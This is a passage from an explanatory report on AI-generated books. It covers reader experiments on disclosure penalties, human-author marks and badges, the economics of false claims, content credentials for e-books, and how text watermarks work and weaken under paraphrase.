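There is little sign so far that good authors are leaving. The number of new books without AI text was higher in 2025 than in 2022, and established authors released more. But any loss would show up late, and neither study would capture authors who never start a first book. According to the theory, newcomers should suffer first, but the data on them are the hardest to interpret because the number of human-written books could rise even as fewer new human authors enter the market.

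Average quality has clearly fallen because weak books entered the market. In Akerlof's model, by contrast, it falls because good sellers withdraw. Readers' use of human-written books has stayed about the same. Quality at the top of the market hasn't declined, and AI books are getting closer in quality to the rest.

The genre-fiction sample shows little sign that readers have retreated to known names. If they had lost trust in strangers, unfamiliar books would struggle to reach the top of the charts. But new titles displaced old ones quickly, and by the end of the period books with substantial AI text made up 31% of new entries to the top 25. Some AI producers have also built brands. One author name earned $1.7 million from eight such books in a year, before Amazon's cut.

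But the sample contains only self-published novels released since 2023. If some readers went back to authors they already trusted, or to established publishers, the sample would show only lower revenue for the new books that remained. The decline in revenue per book could therefore be partly due to this shift. A study that also tracked older and traditionally published titles could detect it.

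## Do buyers care once they are told?

Readers rate a story slightly lower when they learn that AI wrote it, but there is no good evidence yet that they would pay less for it. Amazon's sales figures can't show whether buyers care, because Amazon doesn't tell customers which books contain AI text. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the label and keep the text the same.

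### The disclosure penalty

Business school researchers Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 such experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The experiments had 27,491 participants in total. Typically, each person read one short poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some, chosen at random, that ChatGPT had written it and told the others that a person had. Everyone rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment from 1 to 7.

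Participants gave ratings that were 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved, a drop known as the disclosure penalty. A story that would have scored 5.0 scored about 4.7. In several experiments the supposed human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study," so the penalty didn't depend on the human author being famous.

The researchers tried many ways of removing the penalty. They compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and sad texts with happy ones. They also told participants what the AI could do and described it in more human terms. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment with 2,739 people, the penalty in ratings of creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens, but the penalty in ratings of quality did not clearly change.

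PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that participants judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had used AI as a tool as when told that AI had written it. A label that doesn't distinguish light from heavy AI use could therefore hurt a novelist like Rie Qudan, who said AI wrote about five percent of her book, as much as someone who wrote none of theirs.

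Perceived authenticity was the strongest explanation for the lower ratings, but perceived effort also mattered. In one experiment, the rating penalty disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought had gone into the text. This adjustment doesn't prove that readers gave lower ratings because they thought less effort had gone into the text.

The results varied around this average. In an experiment with 2,755 people, the label lowered enjoyment but had no clear effect on ratings of creativity or quality. The experiments ended in mid-2024, and Berg and his coauthors leave open whether the penalty will last as people get used to AI writing.

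The penalty may depend on genre. Before ChatGPT existed, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) told readers that AI had written a short story and measured how absorbed they became in it. The label reduced absorption in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. That fits the result for alien characters, though both findings could come from chance differences between a few texts.

Labels seem to matter less for news. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2026) tested 11 outcomes and found a clear preference for news that readers thought a person had written on two of them, authenticity and trustworthiness. Readers of health guides or history books might care about the same two qualities.

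### A null result that fits a small penalty

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that author labels had no reliable effect on readers' responses to short fiction. Claude wrote two uplifting summer stories of about 200 words, and each participant read one. A line above the story credited either "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer," or Claude, and some participants saw no such line.

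| Author line | Average rating (1–7) | Typical estimate of the writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| AI author | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The AI label lowered the average rating by about 4%, close to the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments. But with only 254 people in the analysis, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The result is therefore consistent with both the larger experiments' finding and no penalty at all.

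The label did change readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, which were about 23 times as high when they believed a person was the author. Whatever the label, readers who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more.

Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people but excluded 43 from the analysis because they couldn't correctly recall who the author was supposed to be. The text was very short, and any information about its author came immediately before it. A shop can't exclude customers who overlook a label, so the label would probably have a weaker average effect there than in an experiment.

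### When readers like the AI story better

Studies measure the disclosure penalty by comparing the same text with and without disclosure. But buyers choose between different texts, and the AI one may be more appealing. *Bot or not* (Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, *Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), discussed earlier for its tests of whether readers can identify AI stories, also measured how much people liked the stories.

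In this part of the research, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Some of the labels were deliberately false so that the researchers could separate the effect of the text from the effect of what readers believed about it.

Il Foglio reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that readers rated a story about 3% higher when they believed a person had written it. The highest scores went to AI stories that the researchers had falsely credited to a person, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). A seller who doesn't disclose that a text is AI-generated benefits from both effects.

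If the effects of label and authorship simply add up, the human stories would have scored lower than the AI stories even with correct labels. On a scale where a human story labeled as AI scores 100 for quality, the same story labeled as human would score about 103, and an AI story labeled as AI would score about 106.

Three stories of each kind are too few to represent human or AI fiction in general, and different human stories might have reversed the ranking. Holloway notes in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that much of the speculation about the result is that many readers prefer clear, simple stories to complex ones. If so, the AI's advantage could be smaller among readers who want difficult fiction.

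### What people would pay to finish a story

People can give a low rating without giving anything up, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, also asked 654 Americans to give up money or time. Before reading a story, all of them read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, and the researchers described the story as representative of his work. GPT-4 had actually written it in his style. The researchers told only one group this, so the other group believed that the story was Brown's. In effect, the experiment compared an openly labeled imitation with one passed off as authorized work.

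The story stopped in the middle, and participants stated the most they would pay out of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. The researchers then drew a price at random. Participants who had offered at least that much would pay the drawn price and read the ending, while the others would keep the full bonus and not read it.

Under these rules, people do best by answering truthfully. Suppose the ending is worth 18 cents to a reader. If she offers 10 cents and the price turns out to be 12, she misses something she would have been happy to buy. If she offers 30 cents and the price is 25, she pays more than it is worth to her. When the question is hypothetical, people can say they value human writing without paying for it.

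Participants also said how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text in exchange for the ending. The researchers had said they would choose between money and work at random. The draw came out as one minute of work, so nobody paid in cash, but participants didn't know that when they made their offers.

The AI label lowered the story's ratings, most of all for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere, but it had almost no effect on the offers. Both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and the time they were willing to work differed by about two seconds. The AI group spent only about 2% less time reading, though fewer of them remembered a detail of the story afterwards.

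The experiment can't rule out a modest effect on price. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, so we would expect it to lower offers by about 1.3 cents, or 7%. Judging from the reported averages and significance test, the data are compatible with buyers paying up to roughly 2.5 cents, or 14%, more for a story labeled as human.

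After making their offers, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of them said it was more meaningful, and nearly two-thirds wanted to protect writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story much lower but offered about as much as those who thought Brown had written it.

Abel and Johnson conclude that people's stated preference for human authors may be a poor guide to what they will pay. The evidence is weaker for the people who stated that preference, because there were only about 240 of them. If their offers varied as much as everyone else's, a premium of about a fifth could have gone undetected.

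The setting may also have hidden a preference for human writing. Participants had already read half the story and wanted to know how it ended, whereas a shopper who sees an AI label may never start reading. They also decided in private, so paying extra could not show others that they support human writers. Most had probably never read Brown before, so an author's regular readers might react differently.

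### When nobody says who made it

Without a label, people tend to believe that humans made the works they like. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed an online test in which more than 11,000 people judged whether a human or AI had made each of 50 pictures and named their favorite. People who chose a picture as their favorite were 22 percentage points more likely than others to judge it human-made. The pattern held for all 50 pictures, including the 26 made by AI.

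Respondents named their favorite after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen only from those they already considered human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalyzed Porter and Machery's experiment with AI poems, in which 230 people had rated each poem before guessing its source. For each extra point they gave a poem on the seven-point quality scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person had written it. The gap in ratings between poems readers believed were human and those they believed were AI was about as large as the effect of telling readers who wrote them.

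Disliking AI art did little to keep people from unknowingly choosing it as a favorite. Its strongest critics chose AI-made favorites less often than its strongest supporters did (47% against 60%), but the critics who chose one were more likely to believe that a person had made it. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of respondents named an AI-made favorite that they believed a person had made.

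The test's participants were readers of one blog, and they judged pictures, not books. Still, a reader who objects to AI writing but enjoys a knockoff will probably take the enjoyment as a sign that a person wrote it. That may be one reason the "Blake Whiting" histories got warm reviews, and it means the readers who care most about AI can't be relied on to warn others about good imitations.

### What labels do to unlabeled books

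Most label experiments show each person a single text, but a bookshop mixes human and AI work, and this difference can change the result. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who believed AI had written an Airbnb host's profile trusted the host less only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. In the mixture, hosts lost trust both when a label said AI had written their profiles and when participants merely suspected it.

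Suspicion can therefore hurt human authors whose books carry no label. In the earlier example, a reader with 58% accuracy wrongly suspected 336 of 800 human-written books. If suspicion lowers a rating by as much as a label does, the average human-written book's rating falls by about 2.6%. But most shoppers probably don't examine every title this closely. In experiments with personal messages, recipients who were told nothing about AI showed no suspicion, and those given a general warning that the sender might have used it still formed overly favorable impressions.

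Labels can also make readers trust unlabeled books too much. Suppose that 200 of a shop's 1,000 books are AI-made and 60 of those are knockoffs. Sellers label 100 of the honest AI books and none of the knockoffs. The chance that an unlabeled book is AI-made falls from 20% before labeling to 11%, so a missing label is useful evidence that a book isn't AI-made. But the chance that it is a knockoff rises from 6% to 6.7%. A shopper who takes a missing label as proof of authenticity is therefore slightly more likely to pick a knockoff than before.

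There is evidence that people read a missing label this way. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that participants who saw warnings on some false news headlines rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Nobody seems to have tested this with books. Todasco and Cesare's unlabeled stories scored lowest, but each participant saw only one story and had no labeled one to compare it with.

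### How large a premium the evidence supports

The evidence supports a small average preference for human authorship, perhaps 3% to 6% in ratings, but it doesn't establish that buyers will pay more. If the upper limit from Abel and Johnson's experiment carried over to books, and an AI guide of equal quality sold for $3, a human-written guide could sell for about $3.42, far below the $8 that the author in the lemons example needed.

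Even a tiny premium for human writing could decide sales when prices are equal. A reader who would pay $10.10 for a human-written novel and $10.00 for an AI one will buy the human one if both cost $9.99. If the AI novel costs a dollar less, she will buy it instead. Payment for a single story can't show how many sales would shift this way.

Some readers probably care much more than average. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while enthusiasts penalized it little or not at all. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports a similar pattern for Sears and Weisberg's ratings. A small group willing to pay several dollars extra could support some authors even if most readers paid nothing more. Abel and Johnson found no sign of such a group, but their participants couldn't offer more than 50 cents.

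Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) mentions cases in which authors lost a deal or had a book withdrawn after an accusation, which is far worse for an author than a 6% lower rating. But publishers who react this way may be worried about contracts and reputation as well as what readers want.

We lack evidence on how sales change when a shop shows the label. Amazon could show a random half of its customers what sellers have told it about AI use, then compare the two groups' purchases, refunds and later purchases from the same author. Including well-known authors and varying the price difference would also show whether an author's regular readers will pay more for the authorized work.

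## Do human-author marks and verified-author badges work?

There is no good evidence yet that a human-author mark helps a book sell, and the best-known mark relies on the author's word. Labels in other markets have worked better when buyers thought they were hard to fake, or when somebody checked the sellers. A badge that confirms an author's identity would expose different knockoffs, mainly those sold under a real author's name.

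### How an author gets the Human Authored mark

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark for members in January 2025, and in March 2026 opened it to all authors of books published in the US. It is a certification mark, which others may use only if their product meets the owner's standard. The Guild's standard is that people must have written all but a trivial amount of the text.

The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* describes how authors get the mark. An author who isn't a Guild member opens an account and proves their identity through Veriff, an online verification company. Members skip this step because the Guild verified them when they joined. Every author then signs a license for each title, promising that the work meets the standard, and non-members pay $10. Co-authors must each sign before any of them receives the mark. The Guild then issues an image of the mark and a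 registration number, and lists the title in a public database.

Authors can register only ten titles a year without special permission (Publishers Weekly, 2026), while Amazon lets a seller upload ten every week.

The license permits spelling and grammar checkers that correct individual words, and AI-made indexes and tables of contents, but not AI that rewrites whole sentences. The Guild also objects to the mark appearing on AI-generated cover art, although the mark certifies only the text.

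The Authors Guild's original terms for its Human Authored mark let authors use AI for "brainstorming" and "outlining." After some authors complained, the Guild accepted that a detailed AI outline could replace much of a writer's own creativity and removed both words, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. It now accepts AI planning only at a very high level, and says that developing characters or plot with AI goes against the spirit of the mark.

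Many shoppers will never see the mark. Under the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines*, it can be at most an inch across and typically goes on the back cover, which search results don't show. Even on the front of a six-inch-wide paperback, a one-inch mark would shrink to a sixth of an inch when the cover is displayed an inch wide on a screen. Authors can also add the mark to the book's description in the shop. According to an earlier version of the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild can protect only the logo and the small figure inside it, so a seller could print the plain words "Human Authored" without a license.

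In its annual report, the Authors Guild (2026) counted more than 1,250 authors and nearly 4,000 titles in the program's first year. In March 2026, the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly that the program had more than 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles. These counts are hard to reconcile because the second has about 1,750 more authors but only about 1,000 more titles. The later author count may include people who signed up without registering a book. Neither count shows how many marks the Guild has withdrawn.

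Even 5,000 marked titles would be only about a third of one percent of the 1.45 million e-books without AI text that Reimers and Waldfogel estimate Amazon added in 2025. A shopper can therefore infer almost nothing about a book from a missing mark.

### What happens if an author lies

The Guild doesn't check manuscripts, because it considers no AI detector reliable enough. It relies on staff monitoring and on reports from readers and authors. It can order a seller to stop using the mark, ask shops to remove the book, or sue for breach of the license and trademark infringement.

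The Guild points out that publishers already rely on authors' contractual promises of originality instead of verifying them. But a publisher also edits the book and controls the payments, so it has more chances to notice a problem and more power to act than the Guild, which has a signature and an identity check.

Proving that an author's claim to the mark is false would be difficult. If detectors aren't reliable enough to justify refusing a mark, their results alone are unlikely to win a lawsuit. The Guild would need other evidence, such as a chatbot's remark left in the text, a witness, or the author's drafts and chat records. According to Rasenberger, the contract makes authors liable for AI text they know about, so an author who blames a hired acquaintance, as *Shy Girl*'s author does, might have a defense.

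### Marks with other kinds of checks

The Society of Authors, the Guild's UK counterpart, launched a Human Authored scheme in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that more than 1,400 authors had joined by September and registered over 2,000 books. The scheme is open only to members and accepts only books published since 2020. A Canadian launch followed in late November. John Degen, who worked on it, says nearly 100 authors had registered by the next morning. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (Degen, 2026), he describes the label as a promise to readers, not proof.

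The three programs use the same name but define it differently. The Canadian one allows AI for brainstorming and outlining, according to the Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* reports that the UK scheme permits brainstorming. A novelist who had a chatbot outline her thriller, then wrote every sentence herself, would probably qualify in Canada but could go against the spirit of the US mark.

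Books By People, a UK company, checks more than a signed statement. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that at its launch in October 2025, the company planned to certify publishers after evaluating sample titles and editorial practices, and that it rejected AI detectors as too easy to deceive. Its first four partners were small independent presses. According to the company's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, it also reviews individual titles, using accounts of how the book was written, the manuscript's history and an analysis of the author's "signature." Publishers pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish.

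| Scheme | Who can use the mark | What the mark relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Human Authored (US) | Any author of a book published in the US | Identity check and signed license |
| Human Authored (UK) | Society of Authors members | Signed declaration |
| Human Authored (Canada) | Writers' Union members, for books with one author | Legal declaration |
| Books By People | Member publishers | Review of the publisher and of each title's history |
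| Verify My Writing | Writers who pay for a check | Score of at least 95 out of 100 from the detector Pangram |
| The Authenticity Initiative | Authors who pay $50 a year | Pledge not to use AI-generated content |

Each method has a different weakness. A pledge depends on honesty, and Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a cover artist who swore their art involved no AI and was lying. The detector Pangram nearly always missed text from the fine-tuned models, so a seal based on a detector would pass most text like it. Reviewing a manuscript's history makes cheating harder, but a chatbot can also produce rough drafts. Certifying publishers has the advantage that they have a reputation to lose.

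### Jane Friedman's criticisms

Friedman, a Guild member who also has a marketing partnership with the Guild, called certification without independent verification "not meaningful" in a post on her website. She has more reason than most to want protection from fakes, since sellers put her name on five books she didn't write.

She worries less about scammers than about real authors who hide their use of AI or don't think it counts. After a few conversations with small presses that check manuscripts with Pangram, she guessed that between 25% and 50% of nonfiction works contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. Writers can also be unsure about their own work. One commenter on her post asked how an author could remember whether AI had ever fixed a sentence in a manuscript that took years to finish.

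Friedman also sees no sign that readers value certification. She knows of no studies showing that it increases a book's market value, and publishers don't seem eager to use it. She suspects that the mark appeals to authors who feel insecure or want to publicize their opposition to AI. Fortune (2026) quotes her as preferring to judge writers "based on output, not process." An editor can reasonably apply that rule after reading a manuscript, but a shopper has to choose a book before reading it.

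Rasenberger replied that members had asked for the program because Amazon wouldn't publish what sellers disclose about AI. She expects most authors to be honest, and few to risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in liability for a mark they don't need. She also thinks the identity check, fee and limit on titles are enough to deter scammers. Friedman still thinks the mark has negligible market value, though she says her copyeditor, an avid fiction reader, would value a reliable mark.

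The wider evidence on sales doesn't settle the disagreement. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, expect verified human work to sell for more. But the market evidence they cite, such as a portfolio site that bans AI art, doesn't yet show a lasting price difference. The number of registered books isn't evidence of one either, since members pay nothing and may register out of pride.

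### When cheating doesn't pay

Friedman and Rasenberger disagree mainly about incentives, which economists analyze with the idea of a separating signal. This is a signal that honest sellers find worth buying and dishonest sellers don't. For a human-author mark, the condition is

honest author's cost < what the mark earns < cheat's expected cost.

A cheat's expected cost is the fee plus the chance of being caught times the penalty. Suppose the mark earns a title $2,000, the fee is $10, and the penalty for a proven false claim is $50,000. Cheating is then profitable unless the Guild catches more than about 4% of cheats ($1,990 ÷ $50,000 = 3.98%).

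The fee has almost no effect on this result, because honest authors and cheats pay the same amount. It deters only sellers who expect the mark to earn them less than $10, who may include many sellers of throwaway knockoffs. Rasenberger's argument therefore applies best to the crudest scammers. The table shows how many cheats the Guild would need to catch when the mark is worth more, and when the cheat can't pay the full penalty.

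| What the mark earns a title | Share of cheats to catch if the penalty is $50,000 | Share to catch if the cheat can pay only $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | 2% |
| $500 | 1% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 4% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 20% | More than 100%, so cheating always pays |

The last column probably better fits an anonymous or foreign seller. The Guild says that scams aimed at authors come almost entirely from countries where US judgments are difficult or impossible to enforce, and some sellers of knockoffs will be just as hard to reach. Rasenberger also puts the cost of a lawsuit at six figures at least, so a single case could use up the fees from 10,000 paid titles. An established author is easier to deter because she can be traced and has a career to lose.

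Even at the 14% premium that the earlier payment experiment couldn't rule out, a book would need to earn about $14,300 for the mark to add $2,000.

A mark can be useful even if some people cheat. Suppose that AI produced 200 of a shop's 1,000 books, and that half of the 800 human-written books carry the mark, along with 20 of the AI-made ones. About 5% of the 420 marked books are then AI-made, compared with 20% of all the books. Friedman therefore goes too far in calling an unchecked mark meaningless. But if half the AI-made books also carried it, 20% of the marked books would be AI-made, and readers would learn nothing from the mark. Sellers have little reason to cheat while readers ignore the mark, so a low rate of false claims now wouldn't show that the mark could stay reliable once readers paid attention to it.

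Stricter enforcement also has a cost for honest authors. If a certified author had a 1% chance of wrongly losing $50,000, the mark would need to earn her more than $510 to be worth having. Many authors already fear being wrongly accused of using AI, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026).

### Labels on watermelons

*Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether a label that is hard to copy can improve a market. Watermelon stalls in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang sold all their melons in one pile at one price, even though the melons varied widely in sweetness. When 30 sellers and 150 shoppers tried to pick out the sweeter melons, the sellers had some success, but the shoppers' picks were no sweeter than the rest.

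Bai then worked with 60 sellers in 60 markets over eight weeks. In 40 of the markets, chosen at random, the seller received either cheap stickers or more expensive labels cut into the rind by laser. Shoppers saw the laser label as a costly, credible sign of quality. The stickers looked like ones already in wide use, which counterfeiters had copied, according to an earlier version of *Melons as Lemons* (Bai 2017). The researchers measured sweetness with a meter, and 675 households kept diaries of the fruit they bought and ate.

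Sellers with laser labels offered sweeter melons at higher prices and earned 30% to 40% more profit, while sellers with stickers did no better than the market average. Bai also temporarily paid some sellers to improve quality. When the payments stopped, only those with laser labels maintained the improvement.

The laser label raised shoppers' expectations enough that they tried the better melons, and their next purchases rewarded the honest sellers. But the following season, without the laser labels, every market went back to undifferentiated melons. According to Bai (2021), another version of *Melons as Lemons*, the extra profit didn't cover a small seller's fixed cost for the technology. Bai sees an opening for a larger company that could spread the cost.

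The Human Authored mark is more like the melon sticker, because anyone can copy the image onto a cover. The public database helps buyers spot a fake, but only if they look up the title. A trustworthy inspector matters more for books than for melons, because buyers learn within hours whether a melon is sweet but can't check a book's origin by reading it.

### Claims and badges on eBay

Unchecked claims can raise prices even when they are false. In *Price, Quality, and Reputation* (2006), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Andrew Kato bought ungraded baseball cards on eBay, then had experts grade them. Buyers paid more for cards that sellers described as in top condition, but those cards were no better than the others, and buyers who trusted such claims were defrauded more often. A rise in sales after authors added a human-author mark would therefore show that readers believed the mark, but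 not that it was true.

eBay's "top rated seller" badge relies on the company's records of past sales instead of a seller's promise. Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus (2015) compared nearly identical listings on eBay's UK site from sellers with and without the badge. It increased demand, especially in crowded categories where few sellers had one, and for sellers with short track records. A credible author badge could likewise help newcomers most, since they have no earlier books to vouch for them. The effect would shrink as more authors got one.

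A refund guarantee can partly substitute for a badge. Xiang Hui and colleagues found in *Reputation and Regulations* (2016) that after eBay added buyer protection, the premium badged sellers could charge fell and the market became more efficient overall.

### Which knockoffs would each kind of mark expose?

A verified-author badge confirms that the person named as the author controls the account selling the book. A human-author mark concerns how the text was produced. The table assumes that both are accurate and that shoppers look for them.

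| Knockoff | Would an identity badge expose it? | Would a human-author mark expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A book under a real author's name, like the Friedman fakes | Yes | Only if AI wrote it |
| A near-miss name, like "Joana Stern" | Yes | Only if AI wrote it |
| A biography by an invented person | Yes | Only if AI wrote it |
| An AI imitation of an author's style, under the seller's own name | No | Yes |
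| An AI summary under the seller's own name | No | Yes |
| A printed facsimile, like the copies of *Liturgy of the Ordinary* | No | No |

Human-author marks and verified-author badges don't help buyers detect a facsimile, because the counterfeiter copies the cover along with any mark and registration number on it. A reader who checked the number in the Guild's database would still find the right title and author.

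The Guild's program partly combines the two approaches, since its identity check makes it harder to register a book under someone else's name. But the seller of a fake can leave the mark off, and shoppers won't find that suspicious while almost every genuine book lacks it too. An identity badge would work better if the shop itself checked every author and displayed the result. The shop could still allow pen names by confirming privately that a real person was behind each one. Such a check would also have helped on Goodreads, where the fakes remained after Amazon removed them. According to Bloomberg Law, Goodreads suggested that Friedman join a group of volunteer librarians to ask for the fakes to be removed.

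Twitter, now called X, shows how an identity badge can fail. It originally gave its blue check mark for free to prominent accounts whose identity it had confirmed. In November 2022, it began giving the same check mark to anyone who paid $8 a month, without checking who they were. Within days, impostors were posing as well-known companies, and a fake Eli Lilly account announced that the drugmaker's insulin was free. Twitter suspended the sign-ups. The fee couldn't separate honest users from impostors, because both paid it and an impostor risked little more than losing the account.

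Many users also didn't know what the check mark meant. Madelyne Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, surveyed 299 Americans and found that more than half misunderstood the requirements for a blue check mark. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the design of the paid check mark deceptive. A bookshop that sold author badges without checking identities would risk misleading buyers in the same way, and an impostor who bought a badge would look more trustworthy.

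## Can labels and content credentials show buyers where a work came from?

Content credentials can show buyers who issued an e-book file and whether anyone has changed it since, but they can't show that a person wrote the book. Text also loses such records easily, and no major online bookshop appears to display them. AI labels are simpler, but they usually depend on what sellers declare, and Amazon doesn't show buyers those declarations. European law exempts most books from labeling, while China's rules probably cover e-books but not printed ones.

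### How a content credential works

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a digital file, of where the file came from and how it has changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes the standard. According to C2PA's explainer, the process works roughly like this:

1. The software that creates or edits a file writes a list of claims about it, such as the date, the program and any AI tool involved.
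2. The software calculates a hash, a short code computed from the whole file, and adds it to the record. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible.
3. The software signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer has. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate that identifies the signer.
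4. The software usually embeds the signed record in the file.

A viewing program then recalculates the hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the certificate traces back to a list of trusted issuers. If all three checks pass, it shows an icon. If someone has rewritten a chapter, the hash won't match, and if someone has edited the record, the signature will fail. Without the list, a knockoff seller could make a certificate in the name of a famous publisher. C2PA (2025) chose existing technology where it could, including the type of certificate that secures websites, to make the system easier to adopt.

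The signer of a content credential is usually the program that made the file, not the author. The core standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy, but an extension called *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organization add a separate signature. A publisher that wants buyers to recognize its books would need this extension or its own certificate.

A credential can pass the checks and still contain false claims. C2PA says the system tests whether a record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether its contents are correct. Publishers often have only an author's word about AI use, as McGrath found in Canada, so they could sign a false claim in good faith, and Orbit could have put a valid signature on *Shy Girl*.

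### One e-book from publisher to reader

The C2PA standard has allowed provenance records inside e-books in the common EPUB format since November 2023. Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, who announced the change on a web standards mailing list, hoped it would help against counterfeiting. The same version lets publishers mark passages that AI produced or edited. If Joanna Stern's publisher issued *I Am Not a Robot* as an EPUB, it could sign the file as its issuer and flag, for example, a machine-translated appendix.

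The shop can check the publisher's record when the file arrives. But Amazon and some other shops convert e-books into their own formats or add copy protection, so the file no longer matches the publisher's hash. To preserve the history, the shop would have to check the publisher's record before changing the file, then sign a new record that lists the original file as an "ingredient." The reader's app could verify the shop's signature but couldn't fully recheck the publisher's record, because the converted e-book doesn't contain the original file, so the reader would have to trust the shop's check.

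Some buyers might be able to check where a book came from themselves. Since January 20, 2026, Amazon has let verified buyers download a book as an EPUB or PDF if the publisher has left copy protection off. Publishers have to opt in for books released before December 9, 2025. But the publisher's record would work only if Amazon passed on the EPUB unchanged.

Even these buyers could check the file only after paying. To help someone choose between Stern's book and its imitations, the shop would have to run the checks itself and show the result on the product page.

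A valid record on the "Joana Stern" imitation might mislead a hurried shopper. The seller could produce the book with software that signs its files automatically, and the record would correctly show which program made it. A shopper who mistook the icon for approval would be worse off than with no icon. To spot the fake, the shopper would have to know that the real book carries the signature of Stern's publisher.

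The system also can't detect an exact copy. Someone who resells a duplicate of the publisher's EPUB passes on a valid signature, because nothing in the file has changed. The signature identifies who issued the file but doesn't show whether the seller has permission to sell it.

A missing record does not by itself show that a work is a knockoff, because honest publishers may not use the system and anyone can delete a record. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe." The right answer depends on how many publishers sign their books. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 books are knockoffs, and none carries a publisher's signature. If 10% of the other 900 books are signed, a book without a signature has an 11% chance of being a knockoff (100 of 910), barely above the 10% chance for any book in the shop. If 95% are signed, the chance is 69% (100 of 145). A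 missing record would then be a serious warning, but 45 authorized books would also look suspicious, many of them probably from small presses and self-published authors.

### Why text is harder than images

Images are usually shared as files, which can hold a record of where they came from, but text is often shared as words alone. Someone who copies a chapter from an e-book into an email normally leaves the e-book's record behind, and a printed page can't hold one. A screenshot also loses an image's record, but a screenshot of a photograph is usually a worse copy, while a retyped novel is as good as the original.

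As late as 2025, C2PA guidance listed text among the formats that couldn't hold an embedded record, and suggested storing the record online instead. Version 2.4 of the standard offers three ways to attach a record to text, according to the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Web pages can carry the record in their code, and structured text files can carry it in a comment block. For plain text, the software converts the record into invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally adjust how the preceding character looks. Unicode, the standard set of computer characters, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a string of them can encode a whole record.

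The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but not retyping, printing or software that removes unusual characters. If someone copies a single chapter, the hash for the whole text won't match the copy. The method can help an honest publisher whose article other websites repost, but a knockoff seller has a strong incentive to remove the record.

If a work's C2PA record has been deleted, a "soft binding" lets software find a stored copy by looking up a fingerprint of the content or reading an invisible watermark. A shop could also use fingerprints to compare new uploads with signed books. This might have caught the supposed biography of Sarah Kendzior that reproduced her own book almost word for word, but it wouldn't catch a new text in her style.

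A text generator can hide a watermark only in its choice of words, whereas an image generator can slightly change millions of pixels. In a well-known method published in 2023 by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones more likely. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text will be about 50% green.

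Suppose a watermarked model writes 200 words, of which 150 (75%) are green. Ordinary text would have about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7 words. The watermarked text is about seven standard deviations above that average, which almost never happens by chance.

Paraphrasing weakens the pattern quickly, because a word's color depends on the word before it. If someone replaces half the words at random, only a quarter of the original pairs remain, and the green share falls to about 56%. In a 200-word passage, that is less than two standard deviations above average. But in a book of 80,000 words, it would mean 5,000 extra green words, while chance typically produces a difference of about 140. A seller who edits a watermarked book this way could therefore hide the pattern on any one page but not in the whole text.

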